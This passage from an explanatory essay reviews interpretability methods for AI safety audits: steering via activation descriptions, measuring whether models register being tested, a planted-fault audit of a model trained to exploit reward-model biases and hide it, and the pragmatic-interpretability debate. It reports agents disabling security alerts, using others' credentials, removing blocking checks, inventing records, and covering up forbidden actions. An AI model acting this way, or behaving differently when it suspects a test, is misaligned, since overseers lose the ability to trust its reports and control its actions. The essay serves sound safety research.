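The researchers also tested some descriptions by editing them. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, a description suggested that it was preparing to end on "rabbit". They changed the words about rabbits to words about mice and passed both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two rebuilt vectors, Δ, gave a direction in which to push the model:

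new h = h + α ‖h‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. The push worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. In another experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common. This second test is more convincing, since the edit did not contain the word that the researchers wanted the model to produce.

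### Whether a model registers that it is in a test

Release decisions depend heavily on tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In one Anthropic test, the model has found out that the engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but a description of its internal activity included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

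To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and had a model grade whether it referred to a test. One positive description was enough to mark the whole transcript. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand. On ordinary coding sessions, the method marked 2 of 50 transcripts, both of them conversations about designing tests. It marked more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the evaluated model never mentioned a test in writing.

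The researchers can't directly observe whether the model registers that it is being tested, so they changed things that should affect whether it does. More realistic prompts lowered the measured rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations they tried, although several differences were small enough to be noise. Steering the model's activations towards or away from a direction for "being tested" changed the rate as expected.

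The absolute rates mean little. Two positives in 50 are compatible with a true rate of up to 12%, so a 5% threshold is not clearly above the background. The rate also depends on how many tokens the researchers sample, because one token is enough for a positive. In the blackmail scenario, the method found fewer cases than checking the written reasoning did, because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand often missed the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figure only to compare evaluations. The check can require generating up to 25,000 tokens per transcript, so it suits a few hundred audit transcripts better than live traffic.

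Awareness of a test doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI found in a recent study that models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about how someone will judge their behaviour) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The gap may be due to what models infer about a test's purpose. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for ranking models even though its failure rates didn't match those in production.

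### A test with a planted fault

Nobody knows beforehand what is wrong with a real model, so researchers also plant a fault and see whether an auditor finds it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The model had learned of 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate, from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

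The auditor was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that could question the target model and use various tools. It had to discover that the target's odd habits came from its knowledge of reward models' biases. Auditors with natural language descriptions could do this without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and found descriptions that referred to known reward model biases. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they had features for individual habits but none for the idea that links them.

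The results depended on the setting. Descriptions from a verbaliser trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. When the auditor could search only the early training data, which contained the planted documents, ordinary search did well and the descriptions added nothing. The descriptions also did not help auditors find significantly more of the individual habits. Planted faults are of a known kind and come from written documents, which may not be true of faults that occur naturally.

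*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* concludes that the descriptions are worth using in audits before release, as a source of hypotheses to check with other methods. It also objects that generating hundreds of tokens to interpret a single activation takes a lot of compute.

### What a release decision rests on

When making training and release decisions, OpenAI combines fixed evaluations with observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments, and adversarial testing. Because nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter, OpenAI treats all of these methods as approximations of deployment, each of which misses different things.

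Some of the evidence comes from monitors. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misbehaviour and uses the trend to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. On internal traffic, it found an agent that had turned off security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it had applied the instruction to monitoring notifications too. OpenAI also has other models continue real, anonymised conversations from the same starting point, with a language model simulating tool responses, so that it can compare models on identical tasks.

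OpenAI uses auditor agents to find failures too rare to show up with its other methods. These agents change tasks and environments until the model misbehaves. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their work, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into new fixed evaluations, and it wants this auditing to become a central part of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

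Circuit tracing is not among the evidence that OpenAI lists. When an auditor agent finds a failure, that is enough to act on without a trace. A trace might add the cause, which might show which other tasks are at risk. When an auditor agent finds no failure, that is much weaker evidence that none exists. Knowing the model's mechanism would be most valuable in this case, but no developer has yet shown a mechanism that covers the situations the auditor did not try, for a model it sells.

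### The dispute over assurance

In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that progress in interpretability was urgent. The hope behind such arguments is that people could one day inspect a model directly instead of inferring its character from its behaviour. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a commentary from October 2026, says success would let developers weaken the parts of a model that produce cheating or deception, explain any strange behaviour precisely, and run something close to a perfect "brain scan" on a deployed model at all times. The commentary responds to Cammarata's claim that neurons are easier to interpret than people thought, and treats that claim with caution.

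Running a transcoder on every token would roughly triple the compute needed to serve a model, and tracing every output would take far too much. A permanent scan would therefore have to use probes or something else that needs equally little compute, and their error rates would limit its reliability.

Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda, the best-known sceptic from inside the field, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are doing internally. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a forum post with extracts from the interview, he explains that models turned out to be full of complications, and he doubts anyone will understand enough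 of them to offer the "robust guarantees" some people want.

That reason fits the evidence in earlier sections quite well, since error nodes, frozen attention and compensating features are all complications of this sort. But it is a judgement about the future, and better units or tools could change it.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Nanda, Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy and colleagues, accordingly announced that their team was moving away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team now picks problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are concrete tests that stand in for the real goal. The post also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only if those fail. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*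 (2025), Nanda supported this advice with Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where pushing the model's activity in one direction had worked better than more complex methods.

According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, attempts to use maps of a model's features for practical tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

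Two objections concern what such tests select for. A comment on the Alignment Forum version of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will prove useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the effects of their theories before they had them, and a rule that funds only work that becomes useful within ten years would have excluded both. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum essay, objects more specifically that the pragmatic approach judges interpretability on the same benchmark as methods that don't use a model's internals, even though interpretability has extra overhead. The methods that survive are those that beat the benchmark, even if they taught nobody anything about the model. The essay counts natural language autoencoders as a failure on both standards, because a reader can't tell which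 part of an activation led to a given statement, and the verbaliser can invent what the reader is trying to monitor.

The second half of that complaint is too strong. The descriptions helped Anthropic find real faults in training data, so they passed a practical test. The first half does identify a real drawback. Good benchmark performance shows that a method works on similar cases, but the compact proofs for small transformers required understanding the mechanism, and work that aims only to beat baselines is unlikely to produce that understanding. The DeepMind team could fairly answer that nobody has extended such proofs beyond toy models, while probes already protect real systems.

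A year later Anthropic moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main goal used to be to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Circuit tracing grew out of that goal. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main practical aims are to monitor misalignment that a model does not put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models process information and generalise.

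Lindsey's reasons come mostly from recent events. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may be getting weaker, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the public needs an understandable account of why. Explaining these incidents often depends on knowing what happened inside the model when it acted, or which parts of the context drove its decision.

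The two organisations that did most to develop circuit tracing with transcoders have therefore stopped treating a complete account of a model as their main goal. Tracing may still be useful for investigating which parts of the context drove a single action, since attribution graphs address that kind of question. By the earlier estimate, a complete trace of one output token after a 10,000-token session would cost $1,500 to $3,000 in GPU time on a model of moderate size. That is far too much for monitoring, but a company investigating a break-in by its own agents could easily pay it. The investigators would still have to prune and read more than two million feature nodes, and could miss a step that took place in the attention patterns.
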